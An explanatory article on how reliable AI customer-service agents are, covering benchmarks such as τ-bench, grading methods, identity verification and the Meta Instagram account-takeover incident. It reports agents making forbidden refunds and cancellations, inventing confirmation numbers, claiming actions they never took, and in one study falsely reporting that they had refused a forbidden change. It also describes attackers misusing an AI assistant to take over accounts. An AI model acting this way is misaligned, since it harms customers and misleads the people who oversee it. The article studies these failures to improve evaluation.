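# How reliable AI agents are in customer service, from insurance claims to technical support

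## What an AI service agent does on a claims or support call

An AI service agent is a program that talks with a company's customers, looks up their records and, where the company allows it, changes them. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions, a service agent can also use the company's software to open an insurance claim or order a replacement bank card while the customer waits. Banks, insurers, telephone companies and retailers now use such agents on their phone lines and in their chat windows, either alongside human representatives or as the customer's first contact before reaching one.

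Mistakes in this work affect customers' accounts. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe the agents of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. They argue that customer service agents must be more reliable than agents for many research or coding tasks, because one bad conversation can drive a customer away and one wrong action at a bank can lose a lot of money.

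### The parts of a service agent

The language model reads the conversation so far and produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request for the company's software to read or change a record. The software returns a result, the model reads it, and this repeats until the task is done or the model needs something more from the customer. A tool call that changes a record, moves money or alters an account is called a write. The agent can access customer records only through the tools the company's engineers have given it.

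Gupta and colleagues report that an agent typically has 5 to 15 tools. Their account of Nubank's agent for "where is my card?" enquiries lists three: one fetches the customer's profile, one checks the delivery and one reissues the card. The first version of that agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Over the course of ten variants, Nubank added the tools, a step-by-step procedure and a way to spot frustrated customers, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a human representative rose by 29 percentage points. Because so much changed at once, the whole increase can't be attributed to the tools, but without them the agent could tell customers little about their deliveries.

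The company writes standing instructions, which the model receives at every turn along with the customer's words. They set the agent's role, tone and limits. Nubank's instructions include reply templates for common situations and "routines", which are its human representatives' operating procedures rewritten as ordered steps. A separate working memory stores information the agent has already collected, so that it does not ask for the same address twice.

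Company rules are the operating rules that an agent must follow, such as when a refund is allowed or who may approve a payment. A company can write them into the agent's standing instructions, file them in the knowledge base (the documents that the agent searches for terms, rules and procedures) or build them into software. Software applies a rule the same way each time, whereas a model may misread or overlook a rule in a document. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of a live agent in a regulated field, describes a system that combines help articles, the customer data that the agent has permission to see, and fixed business rules as separate sources.

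Rules in documents can also override one another. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests agents at an invented bank, where the standing instructions allow an agent to transfer a customer to a human only when no permitted action remains or the customer has asked for one four times. Guidance in the knowledge base for a particular situation may replace either rule. When it does, an agent that never runs the right search will get the case wrong even if it applies the general rule correctly.

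On the phone, the agent also needs a speech layer. In the older design, one program turns the caller's speech into text, the language model works on the text, and another program reads the reply aloud. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Observe.AI, which supplies agents to call centres. Audio-native models take in and produce sound with no transcript in between. OpenAI describes a third design for its GPT-Live models, in which a speech model keeps up the conversation and delegates the work to a second model.

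AI service agents are less accurate in speech than in text. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared text and voice agents on 278 simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of them in text. Voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026 completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. By April 2026, the best voice score had risen to 67 percent, according to Sierra, the company whose researchers led the study.

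Speech recognition is particularly weak on names and numbers. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that two speech recognisers each got roughly one word in ten wrong on the same 300 workplace recordings, but one preserved 87 percent of the exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other only 79 percent. These errors matter more than a missing "the", because an account number with one wrong digit matches either no customer or the wrong one.

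### Menus, scripts and agents

Earlier automation was much more predictable. An interactive voice response system, the "press 1 for claims" menu, takes each caller through a fixed tree of choices, and a scripted chatbot does much the same with typed messages and prewritten replies. Callers find the menus frustrating, but a menu cannot skip a required step, because its developer fixed the order in advance.

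The model in a service agent chooses the next step, so it can follow a customer who answers three questions at once or changes her mind halfway. It can also make mistakes that a menu cannot. Balaji and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a loan application by skipping the risk assessment and going straight to approval, which gives the customer what she wanted but breaks the lender's own rules.

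A company can limit how much the model decides. In 703 simulated conversations, Balaji and colleagues compared an agent that received the whole procedure in one long instruction with an agent that saw one step at a time, while ordinary software chose the next step based on the result of the last. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or misplaced. With GPT-4o, the average score was 0.56 for the single long instruction and 0.72 for the stepwise design. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 with the stepwise design, higher than GPT-4o with the single instruction. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison between designs is more useful today than the scores themselves. Nubank, by contrast, lets the model direct the conversation and adds compulsory compliance checks. Even so, its engineers put fixed sequences of look-ups into a single tool so the model can't call them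 in the wrong order.

### A call about water damage

In a hypothetical call, a woman phones her home insurer on a Monday morning and reaches an AI service agent. She says a pipe under her kitchen sink burst on Saturday while she was away, and a builder has put the damage at 9,200 dollars. Her policy covers water that escapes suddenly but excludes damage from a slow leak, and it requires her to pay the first 1,000 dollars of any loss. The company's rules let the agent open a claim, but only a human representative can decide whether to pay it.

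1. The agent establishes who is calling (authentication) and whether that person may have the requested action done (authorisation). The builder, for instance, may be exactly who he says he is and still have no right to redirect the payment. An error here sends the money to a stranger, or turns away the woman with the wet kitchen.

2. It finds her record. She may have insured two houses, or share a name with another customer. An error here puts her claim on someone else's file, a wrong-account write, and may disclose that person's details to her.

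3. It looks up the terms of her insurance policy and explains them. If it wrongly tells her that she has no cover, she may give up 8,200 dollars that the insurer owes her; if it wrongly promises cover, she may hire the builder and find out afterwards.

4. It checks her statements against the record: whether the policy was in force on Saturday, and whether anyone had reported a leak at that sink before. If it accepts a false statement, the insurer may pay for a loss it never covered. If it rejects a true one, an honest customer has to fight for her money.

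5. It opens the claim, with the date, the cause and the amount. This is a write, and a slip can leave a claim for 2,900 dollars, or two claims for the same pipe, or no claim at all and a customer who believes there is one. Had the agent also paid her, that would have been a forbidden write, one that the company rules did not allow.

6. It hands the case over to a human representative, with a record of what it has learned. If the handover loses the fact that she was away all weekend, the representative decides on an incomplete story, or she has to tell it again from the beginning.

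Early errors affect later steps. If the agent opens the wrong policy, even a clear and accurate explanation of the terms is worthless, and the rest of the conversation may not reveal the mistake. The tools can guard against some errors. Gupta and colleagues advise engineers to design every operation that writes data so that repeating it has no further effect, because a model may retry when the first attempt times out. They also let the agent confirm an outcome only after the software has reported success. In the woman's case, the first precaution would guard against filing her claim twice, and the second against telling her it had been filed when it hadn't.

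A technical-support call follows much the same order. A man tells his broadband provider that his connection has failed. The agent verifies his identity, finds his account and router model, and looks up the repair procedure. It compares what he says about the lights on the router with the provider's readings of the line, then resets the line or books a technician. The main difference is that he has to carry out some of the steps himself, and the agent has to rely on his description of a router it cannot see. If the diagnosis is wrong, the provider makes a needless visit and the customer spends another day offline.

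### How far deployment has gone

Several of the largest recent announcements from insurers are about work that has not started or has not yet produced results. On November 5, 2026, the US insurer Guardian Life announced a multi-year agreement with Sierra, which builds service agents. Dina (2026) reports in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* that the agents will take about a million calls a year to check dental benefits, along with payments and questions about the status of claims. Guardian gave no targets, so outsiders will have little to judge the results against. Checking a benefit is much easier than handling the water-damage call, since it mostly means reading out a record.

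Allstate, another US insurer, plans to launch a personal assistant in early 2027 that will handle customers' transactions and explain what cover they need. Its chief executive said the algorithms were still being tested, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026). Allstate already uses a simpler service agent, Ask Allstate. The home insurer Hippo launched an AI claims workflow in September 2026. Its design goal is for current staff to handle 30 to 35 percent more claims, according to *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (Beinsure, 2026).

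Observe.AI's stepwise agents handle more than 6,000 real calls a day. The health insurance agency eHealth uses a voice agent to prescreen callers on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Vartabedian (2026) explains in *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* that most of eHealth's customers call during an enrolment period of about 54 days, and the company had struggled with the volume.

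Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) reports recurring revenue of over $400 million a year and names JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Prudential Financial among its customers. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats the company's own count that almost half of the fifty largest US companies are customers. Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim, which gives it a reason to get calls finished, and somebody still has to decide what counts as resolved. Revenue of this size is good evidence that large companies are buying the agents, but very little evidence of how often the agents are wrong.

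Nubank, which has published more than most companies, tested five agents on live customers. Customer satisfaction rose with all five, by between 4.5 and 40 points on a scale based on how likely customers were to recommend the service. The card management agent came within 1.1 points of expert human representatives, while the agent for overdue debts trailed them by 23.6. These are solid operating results, but they measure satisfaction, and a customer who is wrongly told that her insurer will pay for kitchen repairs is likely to be very satisfied. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can usually raise its satisfaction score by sending the hard cases to people.

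### Doing a task once and doing it every time

A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task, but a company with a million calls a year needs to know how often the agent will fail. An agent that gets 99 calls in 100 right fails 10,000 callers a year, or about 27 a day. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a call. Suppose each of the six steps in the water-damage call goes right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, though in practice they won't be entirely. Then only about 94 calls in 100 go right from beginning to end, and nearly 60,000 in a million contain a mistake.

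An average success rate also doesn't show how errors are spread among callers. If an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, every caller may run a small risk of an error, which a second call will probably fix. Or the agent may fail every time for a particular 1 percent of callers, such as those who have insured two houses, and calling again won't help them. Running each test task once can't distinguish these cases, so some testers run the same task many times and count the tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

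A fault in an AI agent's instructions or model can affect every caller at once, whereas human representatives don't all start making the same mistake at the same time. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before replying, because its instructions didn't explicitly require it to. Nubank fixed the problem by adding one line to the instructions, and the new version then did better than the old one on nearly every measure. Nubank gives each new version only 1 to 5 percent of its traffic at first and watches the error rate before sending it the rest.

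## How reliability is measured

Much of the public evidence on the reliability of service agents comes from τ-bench, a test that researchers at Sierra released in 2024, and its later versions. In the test, an agent works for a fictional online shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks what the agent did to the company's records.

### How τ-bench works

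*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 15 tools at the shop and 13 at the airline, and nearly half of them can change data. Each of the 165 tasks follows the same sequence of steps.

1. A simulated customer opens the conversation, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one task she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

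2. The agent applies the company rules, which it has in writing from the start. The airline does not allow changes to a basic economy ticket, but it lets the customer cancel one within 24 hours of booking. When a customer asks to change a ticket she bought yesterday evening, the agent should refuse and offer to cancel it and book another. The software enforces some rules itself, for instance by rejecting a payment card that is not on the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others unaided, such as the number of free bags.

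3. The agent talks and makes tool calls until the simulated customer ends the conversation.

4. A program compares the final database with the correct one (end-state scoring) and searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed. Mei Davis's task has one correct write, the return of the water bottle, and the replies must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 or 0, with nothing for coming close.

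The water-damage call would make a reasonable task of this kind. The simulated customer's instructions would include the burst pipe, the Saturday and the $9,200, and the correct database would contain one new claim and no payment. An agent that opened the claim twice would fail, but one that opened it correctly and wrongly told the customer that her policy covers slow leaks would pass unless the tester also checked for that statement.

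End-state scoring takes little effort to run and always gives the same grade for the same records. But someone has to work out the correct final records beforehand, and each task must have exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times while writing it, to find instructions that allowed two endings. They also acknowledge that an agent can pass despite breaking a rule. For example, it may return the water bottle without getting the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require.

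In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. Scores are now much higher, partly because researchers have since corrected many of the tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the English version while building a Japanese one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87 percent of the airline tasks, 81 percent of the retail tasks and 85 percent of a newer telecom set, in which the agent talks a customer through fixing a phone. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, 85 and 99 percent on the Japanese versions of these three sets. Sierra's researchers have also extended the design to banking and to voice, where agents do worse.

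### Succeeding every time

All of these figures are averages over single attempts, or pass^1. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

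Suppose an agent opens the water-damage claim correctly in six trials out of eight, and the insurer wants to estimate pass^4. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21 percent. Raising 75 percent to the fourth power gives 32 percent, which would be correct if 75 percent were the agent's true success rate. Because 75 percent is only an estimate, that method gives too high an answer on average, a bias that the first formula avoids.

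A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight trials, pass@4 is 100 percent because only two failed, so any group of four includes a success. Pass@k makes sense for programmers when they can automatically identify the attempt that worked, but a customer gets only one attempt.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. Suppose both succeed 75 percent of the time. The first always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is 75 percent. The second has a 75 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^4 is 0.75 to the fourth power, or 32 percent. A company could learn which requests the first agent can't handle and send those to human representatives, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which can fail on any request.

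Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran each τ-bench task four times. GPT-5's average success rate in retail was 79 percent. It solved 58 percent of the tasks on all four attempts, 34 percent on only some attempts, and 8 percent on none. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have solved only about 39 percent on all four attempts (pass^4), so a good part of its failures came from particular tasks.

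### How many trials are enough

An agent that passes every trial in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If an agent fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So 300 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

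The trials also have to resemble the calls the agent will get. Running each of ten tasks 30 times produces 300 trials, which show in detail how the agent handles those tasks but almost nothing about how it handles other situations. The airline part of τ-bench has only 50 tasks. If an agent attempts each once and scores 80 percent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is larger than most gaps between leading models.

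A single test run can easily miss damage that an agent does only occasionally. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models on 20 customer-service and IT tasks, repeating each task 8 to 32 times, and compared the database before and after every run to find harmful changes outside the agent's remit. No model did damage on every run of any task. On tasks where one of the first four models sometimes did damage, a single run showed none 80 percent of the time. For the later models the figure was 58 percent, based on only five cases. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, a system change that first needed a board's approval, and in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need to run that task 18 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once.

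### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that repeated success is only one part of reliability. They took their categories of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants. Each model attempted each task five times.

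Consistency is the extent to which repeated runs end the same way, take the same steps and cost the same. The score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all of five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its outcomes are perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the success rate.

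Robustness is the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when conditions get worse. To test this, the Princeton group introduced faults into a fifth of the tool calls, renamed data fields, changed date formats, and reworded customers' requests with typos and abbreviations. Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rated how sure it was that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results. The constraints for customer service were to make no unauthorised changes, get amounts right, verify identity and resist pressure to bend the rules.

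Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. On both, it rose less than accuracy did. Agents coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. This is a problem for customer service because customers describe the same issue in different ways. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The agents' confidence has become a better guide to their results, and on the airline tasks it also separates successes from failures better than before. This could help a company decide which conversations to send to a person.

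Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier project that automatically searched the logs of τ-bench runs, gives examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000, and in another run it booked business class for someone who had asked for economy.

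The newest models broke far fewer constraints. In the March 2026 results on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67 to 99 percent across 13 agents. An LLM, GPT-4o, judged the transcripts, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the study's weaknesses. They also used the models' least random setting where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest.

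The Princeton group, like Gupta and colleagues at Nubank, holds customer service agents to a higher standard than coding assistants. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings* page, this is because a programmer reads a coding assistant's work before using it, while a service agent acts without that check. A service agent that is right nine times in ten is not reliable enough if nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong.

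### Successes that break the rules

An agent can leave the correct records and still treat the customer badly. Cao and colleagues rechecked the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes against six further conditions. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe those rules correctly to the customer, and report data accurately. It also had to have done what it said it had done, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

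The share of successes that failed at least one condition ranged from 27 percent for GPT-5 to 78 percent for Mistral-Large-3. With the extra conditions, GPT-5's pass^4 in retail fell from 58 to 24 percent, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 46 to 3. The ranking also changed, as Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail by 68 percent to 61 on ordinary scoring but trailed it by 16 to 27 on the stricter scoring.

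The models failed in different ways. Mistral-Large-3 made up prices, flight details and confirmation numbers. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated or broke company rules. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their agreement, and never made the tool call. An insurance customer who is told "I'll open that claim for you now" has no way of knowing that the claim was never opened.

GPT-5 was also the judge in this study and was given the rules and the correct answers. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94 percent or more of the flags for each model. This is good evidence that the flagged violations are real, but it can't show how many the judge missed. The conditions are also strict, since one inaccurate sentence about the rules disqualifies a run just as a wrong refund does.

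*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (83 percent), which shows how much measured reliability depends on how strictly runs are judged. One frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the test's instructions forbade but no customer would notice. A company that wants a figure it can act on should therefore count wrong refunds, false statements about insurance cover and formatting errors separately.

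### Correct agents that fail the test

Scores can also be too low. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's own rules, so an agent that obeyed the rules failed. A few tasks required changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

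The Princeton study therefore used only the 26 sound tasks. The best success rate on those is 83 percent, compared with 59 percent on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, which covers all 50. Much of the agents' apparent weakness came from flaws in the test. Removing the bad tasks also makes the score coarser, though, because each remaining task is worth almost four percentage points.

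Sierra has revised τ-bench since then, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and her instructions don't say which one to use, so the agent passes if it happens to pick the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 percent on six faulty airline tasks in English and 78 percent on the repaired Japanese versions.

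Yano and colleagues found a second flaw, which raised scores instead of lowering them. When a model produced an empty reply or a garbled tool call, the scoring program treated it as a technical fault, retried the trial up to three times and then left it out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its airline trials with empty replies and still scored 93 percent. When they counted those trials as failures, its score fell to 29 percent. Strong models rarely send empty replies, so their scores hardly changed. A buyer comparing cheap models on published scores could have been badly misled.

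Other tests of rule-following have similar faults. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine of them, not including τ-bench, in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. In a tax test, the form required entering zero if a subtraction gave a negative result, but the program that produced the answer key skipped this step. An answer of 703 dollars owed, which followed the form, was therefore counted as wrong because the key listed a refund of 387 dollars. The error affected 27 of 300 answers. In another test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read 259,487.13 dollars as nearly 26 million. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate of three models by more than 80 percentage points on the same answers.

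Xiao and Cai also found scorers that were too lenient. One office task asked the agent to tell each manager what some equipment would cost and whether the budget was enough. The scorer checked only the cost, so it gave full marks to replies that got the budget answer wrong. An insurer could easily make the same mistake by checking that a reply contains "9,200 dollars" but not that it tells the woman she is covered.

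### Limits of simulated customers

A simulated customer lets testers repeat a conversation hundreds of times, but it also makes mistakes, and end-state scoring usually counts these as the agent's failures. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the cause of each failed trial for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights. In the Japanese retail tasks, it attributed 36 of 63 failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test itself. In telecom, it attributed two of only six failures to the simulated customer. Yano and colleagues think the retail figure is high because the simulator follows its guidelines less closely in Japanese than in English. The counts are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

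Some of the simulated customers' mistakes help the agent. Cao and colleagues saw customers confirm an action and end the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and in some tasks it passed as a result.

Even with better simulators, simulated customers may still be clearer than real ones about what they want. End-state scoring works only if the customer's instructions settle who she is, what she wants and what she will accept if she can't have it. Real callers often haven't decided, or don't know which facts matter. The woman with the burst pipe might not mention that she was away all weekend unless the agent asked. Simulated customers are probably easier to serve than real ones, so a high score on τ-bench is best read as a result for customers who know what they want.

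### Grading without an answer key

Live calls have no answer key, so companies commonly have an LLM judge read the transcript and decide whether the call went well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether this gives the same results as end-state scoring. Two agents, one built on GPT-4.1 and the other on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some runs used guards, which are checks that can block or correct a write. Each agent attempted every task three times without guards and three times with each of three sets of guards, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

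The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw the conversation and the tool calls. It gave the same verdict 98 percent of the time when it graded the same conversation twice, but it agreed with end-state scoring only 56 percent of the time, so a team that checked only its consistency would have overrated it. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that end-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that end-state scoring passed.

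To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic grades. End-state scoring agreed with the human labels 82 percent of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and the judge agreed 58 percent of the time. The two people often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the company rules, even after meeting to align their criteria, and no automatic grader did better on that question than answering "yes" every time.

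In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a forbidden write, and the judge passed all 11. In one typical case, the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. Im then tried longer transcripts, stronger judges and judges that had the company rules, and compared them with a simple check that uses no model. The check is based on whether the task called for a write and whether one happened.

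| Grader | Forbidden writes it passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the company rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the company rules | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company rules | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was a better judge than the older models, but it still missed more than half of the forbidden writes. When given the company rules, it caught all of them but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations the agent had handled correctly. A company that used it this way would spend most of its review time on these correct conversations.

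The simple rule was certain to catch all 11 forbidden writes, because it flags every unexpected write and Im counted a write as forbidden only where the task called for no write and the human labels said the write was wrong. Its low number of false alarms is the more useful result. The rule also doesn't check the contents of a write. In 53 conversations, people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about a write. The rule missed 29 of these, mostly because the agent had made the expected kind of write with the wrong details or at the wrong time. It would flag a payment to the woman with the burst pipe, because her call should never lead to a payment, but not a claim for 2,900 dollars instead of 9,200.

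To apply the rule, someone must also state in advance whether each request should lead to a write. This is easy for the water-damage claim, where the insurer lets the agent open claims but never pay them. It is much harder for flight cancellations, where the answer depends on the fare, the time of booking and the reason for cancelling. Even so, a company can easily log every write and have people review the unexpected ones, and Im recommends doing this alongside any judge.

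These results also call for caution about the Princeton safety figures, which depend on an older judge reading transcripts. Khurdi also found that models from one family made the forbidden system change but wrote that they had refused. A judge that relies on the agent's account will record this as a safe refusal. The true rate of violations may well be higher than the Princeton group reports, though their judge checked for specific violations, while Im's gave only a general pass or fail.

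Without guards, Im's agents made forbidden writes in 19 percent of airline conversations and under 1 percent of retail ones. The airline tasks are designed to tempt the agent to break rules, so neither figure predicts the rate on live calls. The guards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. The strictest guard was a second model that checked each write before it took effect, sent back the ones it rejected, and ended the conversation if the agent could not get a write approved. In retail, with GPT-4.1, this guard turned 17 good outcomes into bad ones and 4 bad ones into good, but the difference could be due to chance once all eight comparisons are accounted for.

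Im traced two of the wrongly blocked requests to the summary given to the checking model. The summary included only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one case, the order's status began at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of evidence. In the other, the summary left out the start of the conversation, where the customer had proved her identity, and the checker refused her cancellation on the grounds that nobody had verified who she was. Im did not fix the summary and rerun the test, so the result is stronger evidence against this guard than against guards in general.

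## Verifying who the customer is

Authentication and authorisation need separate checks. The woman with the burst pipe passes authentication when the insurer has good reason to believe that she is the customer named on the policy. Authorisation depends on what she asks for. She can open a claim and check its progress but can't approve her own payment. If she owns the house with her brother, the insurer may want his agreement before it sends the money to a new bank account.

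A company should store both results outside the conversation. A summary of the transcript can omit them, which led one of Im's guards to refuse a legitimate cancellation. Accepting a caller who hasn't been verified is a more dangerous mistake. If a caller says "I already went through security with your colleague", a language model can't tell from the transcript alone whether that is true.

### What each method proves

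Companies mostly rely on five methods, often in combination.

| Method | What a pass shows | Whom it shuts out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details, such as a date of birth | The caller knows facts about the customer | People who have moved or forgotten an answer, and callers whom the agent mishears | Relatives, former partners and data thieves know the same facts |
| One-time code sent to a number or email address on file | The caller can read messages sent there | People who have lost the phone or changed their number | A thief takes over the number, or talks the customer into reading out the code |
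| Existing login | Somebody has signed in to this account | Customers with no online account, or locked out of it | A thief has the password or an unlocked phone |
| Voice recognition | The voice resembles a recording the company holds | People who never enrolled, or whose voice has changed through illness | A thief plays a recording or a cloned voice |
| Identity document, with a photo or video | The caller's face matches a document or earlier pictures | People without papers or a camera | A thief forges the document or fakes the video |

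Personal details are the weakest of the five, although agents on the phone rely on them heavily. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop where a customer passes the identity check by giving her email and billing addresses, which any other shop that has sent her a parcel also has.

An existing login is usually the best starting point. When a customer opens a chat inside her insurer's app, the chat is already linked to the account she signed in to, so the agent doesn't need to ask. A phone call has no equivalent, since a caller can fake the number displayed. A login also can't verify a customer who is calling because she has lost it.

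### The Instagram account takeovers

Recovering a lost account is therefore one of the hardest jobs to give to an agent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had long faced criticism for offering locked-out users no human support. It was making progress with other tools, and reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent in the United States and Canada that year. In March 2026, Meta (2026) released an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically replying in under five seconds. Meta also began offering it to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the same two countries.

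Between April 17 and May 31, 2026, attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They asked it to link their own email addresses to those accounts, and the system let them reset the passwords through those addresses without ever verifying that they were the owners. The victims included the dormant Obama White House account, the retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, was also a victim and told Reuters that getting her account back took 5 to 10 minutes.

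Meta discovered the problem on May 31. It turned off the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. Until then, an intruder could read an owner's private messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the intruder might also have entered Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram one.

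The best-known figure for the damage comes from Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Maine took the register offline a week later because somebody had filed two hoax reports in the names of other companies, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Meta's entry is not in doubt, since the company also sent Nebraska a letter about the incident and its notice to users is on file in California, but neither document includes the total.

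Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska, explains how the company counted the 37 people affected there. Meta counted users if somebody had reset their password through the tool, an outsider had probably entered their account, and they had not switched on two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from an app). With two-factor authentication on, an attacker could reset the password but still could not log in. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the 20,225 that This Week in Security reported as a minimum ("at least") is also an upper bound.

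### Why a code sent to a new address proves nothing

A one-time code shows that whoever types it back can read the mailbox or phone that received it. This identifies the customer only if the company already knew the mailbox or phone was hers.

If an insurer sends a code to the mobile number it has held since a customer bought her policy, the code reaches her, or at least someone holding her phone. But suppose a caller gives the customer's name and a new number, then correctly reads back a code sent to that number. Both the customer and a thief would pass this check, because each would supply a number whose messages they could read. If one in ten such callers is a thief, the same proportion of those who pass the check will be thieves.

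To change a contact detail safely, a company has to verify the customer through something already on the account, such as the old phone number or a login. It should also send a notice to the old address, so that a customer who did not request the change finds out. A customer who has lost access to all the old contact details needs a slower process, such as a document check by a human representative.

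### A software bug or too much authority

Meta blamed the takeovers on a software bug. It told Nebraska in a letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in "a separate code path", which should have compared the address the requester gave with the one on the account. Brian Westnedge of Red Sift, an email security company, blamed the design, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

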